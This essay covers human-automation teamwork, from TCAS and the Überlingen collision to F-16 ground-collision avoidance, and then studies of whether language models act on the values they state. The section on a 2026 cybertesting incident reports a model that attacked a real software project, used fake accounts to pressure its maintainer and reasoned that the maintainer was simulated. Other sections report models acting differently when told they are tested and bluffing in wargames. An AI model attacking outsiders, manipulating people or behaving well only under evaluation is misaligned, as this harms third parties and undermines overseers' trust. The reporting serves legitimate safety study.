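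The BFU could not establish why the Tupolev's captain kept descending. He may have trusted the controller more, doubted that TCAS could override a controller, or not known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite order. The controller gave his instruction seven seconds before TCAS did, and the investigators believed the crew would have obeyed TCAS if he had not spoken first.

A similar conflict had nearly caused a much worse disaster in Japan 17 months earlier. The crew of a Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS order to climb, while the crew of a DC-10 obeyed a TCAS order to descend. The pilots swerved at the last moment, and the manoeuvre injured 100 of the 677 people on the two aircraft. European officials also knew of such cases. Law (2002), in *ACAS Bulletin 1*, urged crews to follow TCAS and described a case in which a controller's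 instruction contradicted it. The Überlingen collision happened while the bulletin was still being prepared.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to obey TCAS orders, whatever a controller told them before, during or after the order. That is now the rule. The UK version, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the order immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports the order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

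Engineers changed the equipment too. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its orders, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at almost the same altitude, so they never met that condition. Version 7.1 checks whether its own aircraft is following its orders. If one crew is not, the units can order the complying crew to reverse and give the other crew an order that matches what it is already doing.

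Version 7.1 can reverse an order only when at least 10 seconds have passed since the first order and at least 4 seconds remain before the closest approach. At Überlingen, those limits would have left a window of about 22 seconds for a reversal.

### A rule that pilots often break

Pilots still often fail to follow TCAS orders correctly. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski analysed radar data covering nine million flight hours and classed only 38% of orders as followed. In 58% of cases, the crew did not follow the order or flew the opposite way. Some crews were probably slow, since the share of correct responses was much higher 12 seconds after the order, but even then crews were responding incorrectly to almost a third of orders.

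Responses opposite to the order are the most worrying. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), reports that pilots responded this way to 34% of all orders in the same study. For plain orders to climb or descend, the figure was 22%, FlightGlobal reports, and about half of pilots did not climb or descend fast enough.

Pilots report better compliance than the radar study found. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* found that pilots reported not following 15% of orders and responding the opposite way to 6%. The most common reason for not following an order, at 45%, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. The survey and the radar study used different samples, but some pilots may also think they obeyed when radar shows they responded late or too weakly.

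Disobeying an order rarely causes a collision, partly because few encounters resemble Überlingen. EUROCONTROL estimates that only one aircraft receives an order in 80% of encounters, and both do in 16%. Many orders also come when two aircraft are about to level off safely at neighbouring altitudes. A pilot who ignores an order and comes to no harm may conclude that judging by eye works, even though the other crew could be relying on the order in the next encounter.

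Better training is one remedy, since none of the Tupolev's crew had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator. Another is to leave less for the pilot to do. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow TCAS instructions by linking the system to the autopilot and the flight director, the display that guides a pilot's steering.

### A machine that takes the controls

The US Air Force went further with the F-16 fighter. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then gives them back. Its developers, Griffin, Turner and colleagues, describe it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (2012). Over the previous forty years, a quarter of the fighters the Air Force lost, in accidents or otherwise, were working aircraft that pilots flew into the ground.

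The Air Force had tried warnings first. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when the pilot already has the situation under control. Pilots learned to ignore these warnings, and they missed others because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious from the force of a turn. Extra training did not prevent these crashes either.

Auto GCAS works by repeatedly calculating whether an escape is still possible:

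1. It finds the aircraft's position on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and then pulled up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
3. It scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead, divides it into strips and keeps the highest point in each. If the aircraft is turning, the fan bends into the turn.
4. It compares the predicted path with this profile of high points. If they touch anywhere, it starts the recovery.

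A simplified example shows how late the system can start a recovery. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of height every second. In a 5 g pull-up, gravity leaves about 4 g, or roughly 40 metres per second squared, to bend the path. The aircraft follows a curve with a radius of 250² / 40, or about 1,560 metres, and loses 1,560 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 210 metres, before it is level. If it takes a second to roll upright first, it loses another 125 metres, for a total of about 335 metres.

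A pilot who needs two seconds to react to a warning would use up another 250 metres, so the warning would have to sound at 585 metres. A pilot who intends to pull up at 450 metres would get an unnecessary warning but no automatic recovery.

### Why preventing a crash comes third

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions with the ground. The system stays inactive if preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or interfere with the mission. This order may seem strange for a safety system, since most pilots would put survival above the mission.

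The first requirement allows for the system's own mistakes. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system switches itself off if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, because an automatic "pull-up" could fly an inverted aircraft into the ground.

The second lets pilots do their job. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* notes that fighter pilots have to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation. A system that tried to be as safe as possible would keep pulling them away from the terrain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the development team soon decided that the system had to be "nuisance free". The experience with warnings suggests a reason for this, since pilots who stop trusting a system lose its protection even when they need it.

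The ranking reduces safety less than it appears to, because the system is designed to act only after the pilot can no longer avoid the crash. By then, hardly any pilot who was conscious and understood the situation would object. The pilot and the machine can rank survival and the mission differently and still act compatibly, because the designers let the machine act only when both rankings lead to the same action.

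Auto GCAS also does not depend on pilots obeying it, since it can cancel their stick movements during a recovery. This matters most when the pilot is unconscious.

The Air Force began installing the system on F-16s in autumn 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since then, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of such crashes. Griffin and colleagues report that earlier flight tests showed the system could have prevented every past F-16 crash of this kind with the landing gear up, without interfering with the aircraft's normal operations.

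These figures are good evidence that the third requirement is met in practice. They are weaker evidence that the second is, because a count of rescues can't show how often the system took over from a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. It also can't show how much pilots trust the system.

### Uncrewed wingmen

The pilot and AI wingman in the earlier examples now have real counterparts. In 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, while safety pilots on board stood ready to take over. Two prototype uncrewed jets designed to accompany US fighters, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. A pilot would give such a jet a task, such as searching an area, and software would work out how to fly the jet. US policy requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

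That policy settles who is responsible for a decision to fire, but not which way the wingman turns when a missile appears, and the pilot has no time to approve each turn. One solution would be a rule that the wingman always follows the pilot's turn, which would keep the two within jamming range. But the wingman would have to detect the turn, so the rule would need a second part for when the data link fails, and the pilot would need to know that the link had failed.

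Collision avoidance is simpler than responding to a missile attack, but its rules for uncrewed aircraft are still unfinished. TCAS gives only vertical orders, while ACAS Xu, a newer system for uncrewed aircraft, can also order turns. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL noted that ACAS Xu was not yet approved for use in European airspace. The European Commission (2025) updated its collision-avoidance requirement for large aircraft but exempted uncrewed ones. For fighters, Griffin and colleagues describe a companion to Auto GCAS meant to prevent mid-air collisions in dogfight training, where pilots deliberately fly close together.

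### Command posts

A command post has more time than a cockpit, and it is already clear that the commander decides. But that decision may mean little once an AI system does most of the planning. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), from the US Army's research laboratory, expect future systems to generate many possible plans very quickly. They warn that people could end up supervising the output without understanding it well enough to intervene.

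If a system produces 30 plans and the commander has an hour, the commander can spend two minutes on each plan, or more time on a few that someone or something else has selected. Whoever or whatever selects those few has a large influence on the decision, even though the commander has the last word. Madison and colleagues draw on the principle of meaningful human control, which holds that it isn't enough for a person to press a button because a computer indicates that they should.

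Armies already use two kinds of briefing to check that subordinates have understood an order. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent and outline their tasks. This mainly tests whether they and the commander agree about what matters. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out those tasks, including routes, timing, risks and coordination with other units, so that the commander can check whether they agree about what to do. A unit could pass the first test and fail the second, for example by understanding that it must protect a bridge but planning to arrive after the enemy.

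Madison and colleagues illustrate the need for such checks with the Battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, when an American A-10 attacked a Marine unit by mistake. They blame misunderstandings between units that relied on radio and had not briefed one another face to face.

Staff could ask an AI system for both kinds of briefing. The back briefing would probably be more informative, because a language model can repeat a commander's intent fluently even if that intent hasn't shaped its plan, while staff can check a route or a timetable against the intent. But Madison and colleagues' paper is a proposal for future command systems, so it can't show whether such briefings would catch errors or just take up the time the AI system saved.

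### Can a rule replace shared understanding?

TCAS comes close to getting two crews to act compatibly without shared understanding. The crews don't need to speak, see each other or understand the situation in the same way. Even a pilot who thinks the order is pointless can put the aircraft in the right place by obeying it.

The partners do have to share the rule, though, and know when it applies. The Überlingen controller could not have known that authority had passed to the machines, since nobody on the ground could see their orders. This is why pilots now have to report an order promptly and some countries send TCAS orders automatically to controllers' screens. Understanding the reason for the rule also helps. A captain who knows that the other crew has probably received the opposite order has a much stronger reason to obey than one who sees TCAS as a second opinion.

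One objection is that a fixed rule fails in cases its writers did not foresee. The Boeing's pilots did what the present rule requires and still collided with the Tupolev. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and a smaller jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the 737. The smaller jet's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so neither crew received an order to follow.

One response is to let pilots deviate when they think the order is wrong. Whether this helps depends on how well they can tell wrong orders from correct ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TCAS gives the wrong order in 5 of 1,000 conflicts. Pilots who are free to deviate reject 4 of those 5 orders, but they also reject 2% of the 995 correct ones, or about 20. If a quarter of these 20 mistakes end in a collision, letting pilots deviate causes five collisions and prevents four.

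Pilots are probably not good enough at recognising the exceptions. EUROCONTROL points out that a pilot who sees another aircraft may be looking at the wrong one, and can't tell how the other crew will respond to the order they receive. The Tupolev's commander said he had the other aircraft in sight almost a minute before the collision. The present rule therefore makes an exception only for orders that would endanger the aircraft. For example, a pilot should respond to a stall warning before following the order.

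The alternative is for designers to foresee more cases. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces hand-written logic with a large table of the best action in each situation. Computers calculate the table in advance, using a statistical model of how aircraft move and penalties for collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversed orders. The table covers far more situations than engineers could write rules for, but it still depends on their model and the penalties they choose.

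Designers can also correct a rule after it fails, but this is slow. Europe did not require version 7.1 on all large civil aircraft until December 2015, more than 13 years after Überlingen. In the first five of those years, EUROCONTROL counted eight more cases in European airspace in which the old reversal logic could fall short. Aviation designers can learn this way because similar encounters recur and recorders preserve the details. A commander using an AI system to plan a battle has far fewer comparable cases to learn from and faces an enemy who will look for gaps in the rule.

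## Do AI agents act on the priorities they state?

A commander who wants to know what an AI planner prioritizes can ask it, which is how most people who work with language models learn about them. The answer is useful only if the model acts on it. When researchers ask models about their values and then ask them to choose between two described actions, their choices usually match their answers. But in simulations of long tasks, several recent models have attacked other people's software in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked.

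### Values in words and in choices

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven language models on 56 values, such as equality, loyalty and social power, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. They placed each value in 132 situations, one for every combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, for a total of 7,392 cases.

Each case had two tasks. In the first, the model rated its agreement with the value in that situation from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In the second, it chose between two actions that a language model had written in advance, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. On the topic of health in Nigeria, for example, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power as a value but chose the action that expressed it.

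The models' choices contradicted their statements in 14% to 19% of cases. Shen and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the F1 score, which makes the gap look much larger. The averages ran from .18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to .56 for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An invented example with 100 cases shows how both figures can be right:

| | Chooses the action that expresses the value | Chooses the action against it |
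|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the value | 70 | 10 |
| Disagrees with the value | 10 | 10 |

The model's stated values and choices match in 80 of the 100 cases. But the F1 score ignores the 70 cases in which the model accepted the value both times. It is twice the number of matching rejections divided by the total number of rejections across both tasks: (2 × 10) / (20 + 20) = .50. Since models accept most values, F1 shows how they handle the minority that they reject. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, would be .38. A model's stated values are therefore less informative about its choices than 80% suggests, because a model that accepts most values in both tasks will often match itself by chance.

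Some of the mismatches may not be real contradictions. For example, making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and keeping everyone to a timetable counted as expressing social power. A model could reject social power and still choose this action because it is ordinary good management. Similarly, someone who values loyalty might criticise members of their own religious group out of honesty. People from the relevant cultures checked 90 of the actions for Shen and colleagues and rated 88% as correct. If about one action in eight doesn't clearly express its value, that could explain a good part of a 14% to 19% gap.

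Sensitivity to wording is a less likely explanation here. Shen and colleagues asked each question in eight ways and averaged the answers, and repeated runs changed the results by less than 5%. However, they then reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree", so a model that was almost neutral about a value could be counted as agreeing with it in words and disagreeing in its choice, or the reverse. For most values, the two averages were close.

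The study provides little evidence that newer models act more consistently on the values they state. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, had the most mismatches, but the other six all had mismatch rates between 14% and 16%. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4, had a lower F1 score than GPT-4o-mini. The direction of the mismatches changed more than their number. In nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's mismatches, it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. In about four-fifths of Claude Sonnet 4's, it endorsed a value but didn't act on it. All seven models are now several generations old, and picking an action from a list, as they did in the study, is much easier than carrying one out.

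### Telling an agent what you want

The gap between stated and actual priorities also matters when a person tells an agent what to care about and leaves it to choose. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. It would have acted on the priority it was given, but the traveller had another one that they didn't think to mention.

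Ellis and Huang tested whether people convey their preferences better in words or by example. They had 267 US adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a certain sum against a chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. They had a reason to write good instructions, because an agent's choice could determine their bonus. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's instructions, and another received their 13 choices. Both copies then predicted 13 new choices by the same person, who had made them without knowing they would be used as the test.

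| What the agent received | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 past choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |

Past choices gave better predictions than written instructions on average. The difference of three percentage points is statistically reliable but small, equal to less than half a choice in 13. Past choices were better for 46% of people, written instructions were better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Two well-chosen past choices predicted as well as the written instructions. The results were similar when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with GPT-5.4.

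Written priorities often leave a choice open because they omit how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. This is also why the pilot and the wingman could rank threat, fuel and time in the same order but pick different routes. Suppose someone writes, "I like to be safe, but I'll take a risk for a much bigger prize," and an agent has to choose for them between a certain $10 and a 50% chance of $25. The instruction doesn't settle the choice, because $25 may or may not count as much bigger. If the agent knows that the person once preferred a 50% chance of $24 to a certain $10, it can be fairly confident that they would take the 50% chance of $25.

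Past choices also leave out information. We can't tell from that same choice whether the person would accept an even chance of $18, or why they took the risk. Words can state a general rule, which helps if the writer knows the rule. Claude's description did about as well as the choices themselves, so the information can be put into words. It was also more than six times as long as the average person's instructions and mentioned "expected value" much more often. People seem to have had trouble putting their own preferences into words.

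An agent also has to decide what to do when a person's instructions conflict with their past behaviour. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both kinds of information. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Two agents given the same information about a person can therefore act differently on that person's behalf.

People were poor judges of which method suited them. When asked to choose one of their two agents, 56% picked the one that matched them better, excluding ties, which is not reliably different from chance. This matters for In the Moment, a programme on battlefield and mass-casualty triage that the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2022. In such triage, experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first, and there may be no right answer. The programme's aim is to identify the attributes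 that guide a trusted human decider, such as their attitude to risk, build algorithms that share them, and test whether people are then more willing to delegate. If people judge medical agents as badly as they judged lottery agents, their willingness to delegate won't show whether an algorithm would treat the casualties they would have treated.

### The same orders in a wargame

Wargames are a harder test because one set of priorities has to guide many connected decisions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national-security experts, 214 people in total, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats surround a US carrier group near Taiwan. The president gives every team the same three priorities, in order: protect the lives of US service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis.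 The teams then choose from 21 possible actions over two moves.

The models' responses broadly resembled the experts'. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 individual actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first move, the simulated teams were more likely than the experts to tell ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of a new AI weapon to select targets automatically.

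A match on this measure means only that Lamparth and colleagues found no reliable difference in how often each group chose an action. For example, the experts and a model would match if both fired in half of their games, even if they fired in different circumstances. The study also had only 48 human teams, too few to detect some real differences.

Lamparth and colleagues then ran the simulations with and without the president's priorities. When the orders included the priorities, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to choose some of the orders to hold fire. This may be because protecting American lives came first, which a team can treat as a reason to shoot early or to keep its distance. The priorities affected all three models' behaviour without determining it, since each model changed different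 actions in response to the same three lines.

Describing the simulated players had less effect. Instructions that called every player a strict pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" didn't reliably change the models' choices. But each model wrote the parts of a whole team, and it might have followed such a description more closely if it had played one person.

Those models are now outdated, but a later comparison also found differences in particular actions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, with students given the same briefings and options in four crisis exercises. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match 17% to 33% of the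 time. By the second round, most of the models did little or no better than chance.

The models mostly cited cooperation, stability and limiting risk to justify their choices, and they chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students' choices also became more severe. The justifications and the actions may still be consistent, since a government can impose sanctions together with allies and in the name of stability. But a reader who saw only the justifications would have had little idea how forceful the actions were.

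One group of students played each country, so the comparison has no baseline for how often two human groups would agree. The students were also not experts, so low agreement with them is a sign that the models chose differently, not that they chose badly.

A model may also depart from its stated intentions on purpose. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model announced what it would do, then privately chose its action. The two matched about 70% of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced in 84% of cases when the stakes were low, but usually escalated further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear. These results show that models can use statements of intent strategically, but not how often they would mislead a teammate, since the game allowed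 bluffing and the announcements were for an enemy.

### What changes when a model knows it is a test

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) inferred what models weigh from their ratings instead of asking them. He had 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rate how willing they would be to start a war, from 0 to 100. The scenarios covered every combination of five factors, each either low or high. Regressing the ratings on the factors gives the weight of each factor, as in the lens-model studies of human judges.

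Half the time, the prompt began with one extra sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values." With that sentence, average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. The weights changed as well. The table shows how far a change from low to high in each factor moved the rating up or down, in standard deviations:

| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
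|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | .79 |
| Civilian victims | .81 | .88 |
| Domestic support | .60 | .30 |
| Military victims | .33 | .12 |
| Economic cost | .29 | .08 |

Without the extra sentence, the chance of winning carried the most weight for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims carried the most weight for 12. The shift happened mainly because winning carried less weight. The small rise in the weight of civilian victims could be due to chance.

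Asking a model about its values may give it a similar cue. The model could then describe the priorities it has when someone is examining its values, which may not be the ones it uses during a job. Chupilkin notes that the result doesn't establish that any model was faking. The sentence could also work as an instruction, since a model that reads about human values may assume the user wants an answer based on them.

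### An attack that the model called harmful

An incident in July 2026 led to a more direct comparison between what a model says and what it does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its usual safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

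In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. When a model's record of its work grows too long, a summary replaces it. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

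After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the exercise, but it kept attacking just as often. With all 16 additions, it attacked in every observed run. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was added as well, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. An explicit ban worked far better than facts from which the model could have inferred that it should stop.

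Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

One explanation is that the model's priorities stayed the same while its beliefs about the situation changed. It may always have put real people's safety above the exercise, but believed while working that the maintainer wasn't real. The model's reasoning partly supports this, because it often claimed that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so it concluded that the maintainer was an AI. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

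But honest confusion would probably produce mistakes in both directions. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the task to continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards finishing the task, but had no access to the training data that could confirm it. The models also didn't always act on a mistaken belief. Depending on the model, they considered possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. A priority that a model states when asked can't guide its actions if the model doesn't consider it while working.

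The wording of the question made a difference for some models. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the seven, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. For the others, part of the gap may arise because a question about harm changes the model's answer by drawing attention to something it hadn't been considering. A teammate who relied on that answer would still be misled about how the model would act.

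Awareness of being tested makes the newer models' better results hard to interpret. In a second evaluation, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models raised it much more often. They may have become safer, or better at noticing tests. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might try to deliver malicious code less often with real targets.

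A low attack rate can also have little to do with priorities. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever delivered malicious code, so counting deliveries would not distinguish them. But GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

### The same gap in people

The term "value-action gap" comes from research on people, much of it about the environment. Many people who say that recycling matters don't recycle, for reasons including habit, inconvenience and what people around them do. The Dow Chemical negotiators and the judges in the salary study had a related problem, since the weights they reported didn't match the ones they used. Even with money at stake, Ellis and Huang's participants couldn't fully describe their own choices between lotteries a few minutes after making similar choices.

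People, like machines, therefore sometimes make choices that don't match their words. It is still unclear whether the mismatch is larger in machines, because none of these studies gave people and models the same pair of tasks. The 71% match between people's choices and their instructions can't be compared with the 81% to 86% match between models' statements and actions, because the first involved choices between lotteries, many of them close calls, and the second involved values that the models accepted most of the time.

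The causes probably differ too. Recycling takes time and effort, but a model gives up nothing by ticking a box next to an action, so inconvenience can't explain the mismatches Shen and colleagues found. The hacking exercises are closer to the human case. Partway through a long task, the model found bad reasons for taking the one route that seemed to lead to success, just as people under pressure to finish a job persuade themselves that the rules don't apply.

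A person's colleagues usually have some protection against a gap between what that person says and does, because they have seen how the person behaves when a promise becomes inconvenient, and they know roughly how people in general behave. A new model has no such history, and its fluent answers may make it seem more familiar than it is. However, the investigators were able to put Mythos 5 back at the same moment 25 times and change one fact in its memory, which nobody can do with a colleague.

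## What keeps understanding and action together as the work changes?

A team needs ways to prevent a mismatch or notice one in time, because it can't replay the same moment 25 times during its work to find out where its members began to differ. Different remedies help with different steps from goals to timing. Briefings mostly help with goals and plans, while training and documents help with the division of labour. Once the work has started, confirmations and questions keep the members' understanding of the situation aligned.

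### Before the work

In *Human-AI teams*, Hagemann, Rieth and colleagues (2023) argue that planning together is hardest in new situations, when no standard procedure fits and members have to work out goals and a strategy from scratch. They cite research in which high-performing teams spent more time sharing information and less time deciding on a plan. This may be a reason to use a short briefing to share what each member knows, though well-informed teams may simply find it easier to decide.

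Cross-training teaches members one another's jobs. A radar officer, for example, learns what the pilot needs and when. Lessons about roles may not be enough, since the drone crews that coped best with a high workload in the 2007 experiment had practised with disruptions instead. People can either read about how an AI teammate works or practise with it.

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared the two. Sixty people played a surveillance game in which each flew one aircraft and a rule-based AI agent flew another. They could tell from a safe distance whether a target was hostile, but identifying its weapon meant flying within range and risking damage. The agent's aircraft withstood damage better, so it made sense for the agent to identify the weapons.

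One group of 20 read a six-page description of how the agent chose its targets and what it was good and bad at. Another 20 flew a practice round with it. The control group learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then flew four rounds of four minutes each.

| | Control | Document | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,275 | 1,287 | 1,295 |
| Standard deviation | 236 | 140 | 253 |
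| Quiz on the agent's behaviour (out of 3) | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

Neither kind of introduction made a reliable difference to scores or quiz results, though with 20 people in each group the study could have missed a modest benefit. The introductions changed how people divided the work. Both groups that received one sent the agent after weapons more often than the control group did, especially in the first two rounds. The control group moved towards the same strategy later, so the introductions mainly helped people find it sooner.

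The document also seems to have made people too cautious, since most of those who left all the risk to the agent had read it. A round played that way typically earned about 1,300 points, of which 600 were for identifying every target and 700 for keeping the person's aircraft undamaged. The team could earn another 15 points for each second left on the clock, but only if it had identified every weapon, and the agent was too slow to do that alone. To finish in time, the person had to risk losing health points worth 70 each, so losing one raised the score only if it saved at least five seconds. Many people who tried this lost more than they gained, but the best players earned both bonuses.

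Each method had other drawbacks. Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read, and most people found the agent's formulas too complex to be useful during play. The practice group was more willing to let the agent run on automatic, but reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured training and free exploration. This seems sensible, but they did not test it.

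### Saying it back

In an army exercise, an important event appeared on a large display that the whole staff shared. The brigade commander still called one staff member to make sure they had noticed, because the display couldn't show who had looked at it. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) uses this case to show that people have to manage one another's attention even when they all see the same picture.

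Closed-loop communication keeps understanding and action together for a single message. If a photographer tells the pilot to stay below 2,500 feet, the pilot repeats the figure and the photographer confirms it. Hagemann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had studied its effects in human-AI teams, and that people might find it disruptive. They suggested that it may suit only particularly important or sensitive tasks.

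A rough calculation supports confirming only some messages. Suppose repeating and confirming a message takes five seconds, and one message in 50 would otherwise go wrong. Even if the check catches every mistake, it saves time only when a mistake would cause a delay of more than 250 seconds. A wrong altitude could easily cause that much delay, but a mistake in most remarks between crew members could not.

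Teammates have to state what they intend to do next, because repeating a message only shows that they received it. Klein and colleagues describe pilots of highly automated airliners who wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. An autopilot may compensate for ice on one wing without alerting the crew until it reaches its limit, and the crew then has to take over an aircraft already in trouble. The usual solution is a warning at a fixed threshold, but it tends to come too early or too late.

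Klein and colleagues also argue that people who work together have a "Basic Compact", a largely unspoken agreement to keep coordinating and to signal before they stop. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn others that the car will no longer behave as they expect. A wingman could similarly send a warning before it leaves jamming range.

### Language models and clarifying questions

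Asking a question is the most direct way to find a misunderstanding, but early chatbots seldom asked. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations in which one person acted as an emotional supporter, an English teacher or a fundraiser. At each of that person's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then counted three ways of building common ground, or "grounding": clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and acknowledgements such as "I understand".

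On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain these acts. In the English lessons, teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages and the model in 0.6%, but the model asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did. Shaikh and colleagues attribute part of the problem to preference training, in which a model learns to produce the answers that people rate highly. Someone rating a single reply may well prefer one that gives an answer over one that asks a question.

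Telling a model to ask more questions can make it ask too many, and an assistant that questions everything is tiring to work with. With new instructions, GPT-3.5 raised its rate of follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for people. It still rarely asked for clarification.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether a person and a model can build common ground well enough to act on it. A "helper" saw a pattern of four tiles and told a "worker" by text how to recreate it from a set of 24 tiles, many of them similar. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more that used the same four tiles in new arrangements, so a pair that agreed on names for the tiles could work faster each time. Forty people worked with GPT-4.1, half as helper and half as worker. In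 half of the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact solutions | More with a shared view (χ² = 11.57, p < .001) |
| Improvement over the four puzzles | No reliable change, with or without a shared view |
| Total words | No reliable difference between the two conditions (p = .65) |
| Clarifications and repairs, with a human helper | Fewer without a shared view |

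The last result is the opposite of what earlier studies found in pairs of people, who talk and check more when they can't see each other's work. From the logs, it seems that people stopped checking because it achieved little. One worker asked whether a tile was right, and the model replied that it couldn't see the worker's progress, then gave the next instruction. Another worker had to tell the model to rotate a tile, then tell it again when the same tile came up in the next puzzle.

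People also did most of the adapting. When GPT-4.1 mentioned the tiles' code numbers, some people began to use them, although the numbers were hard to remember. The model kept repeating long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" after its partner had shortened them.

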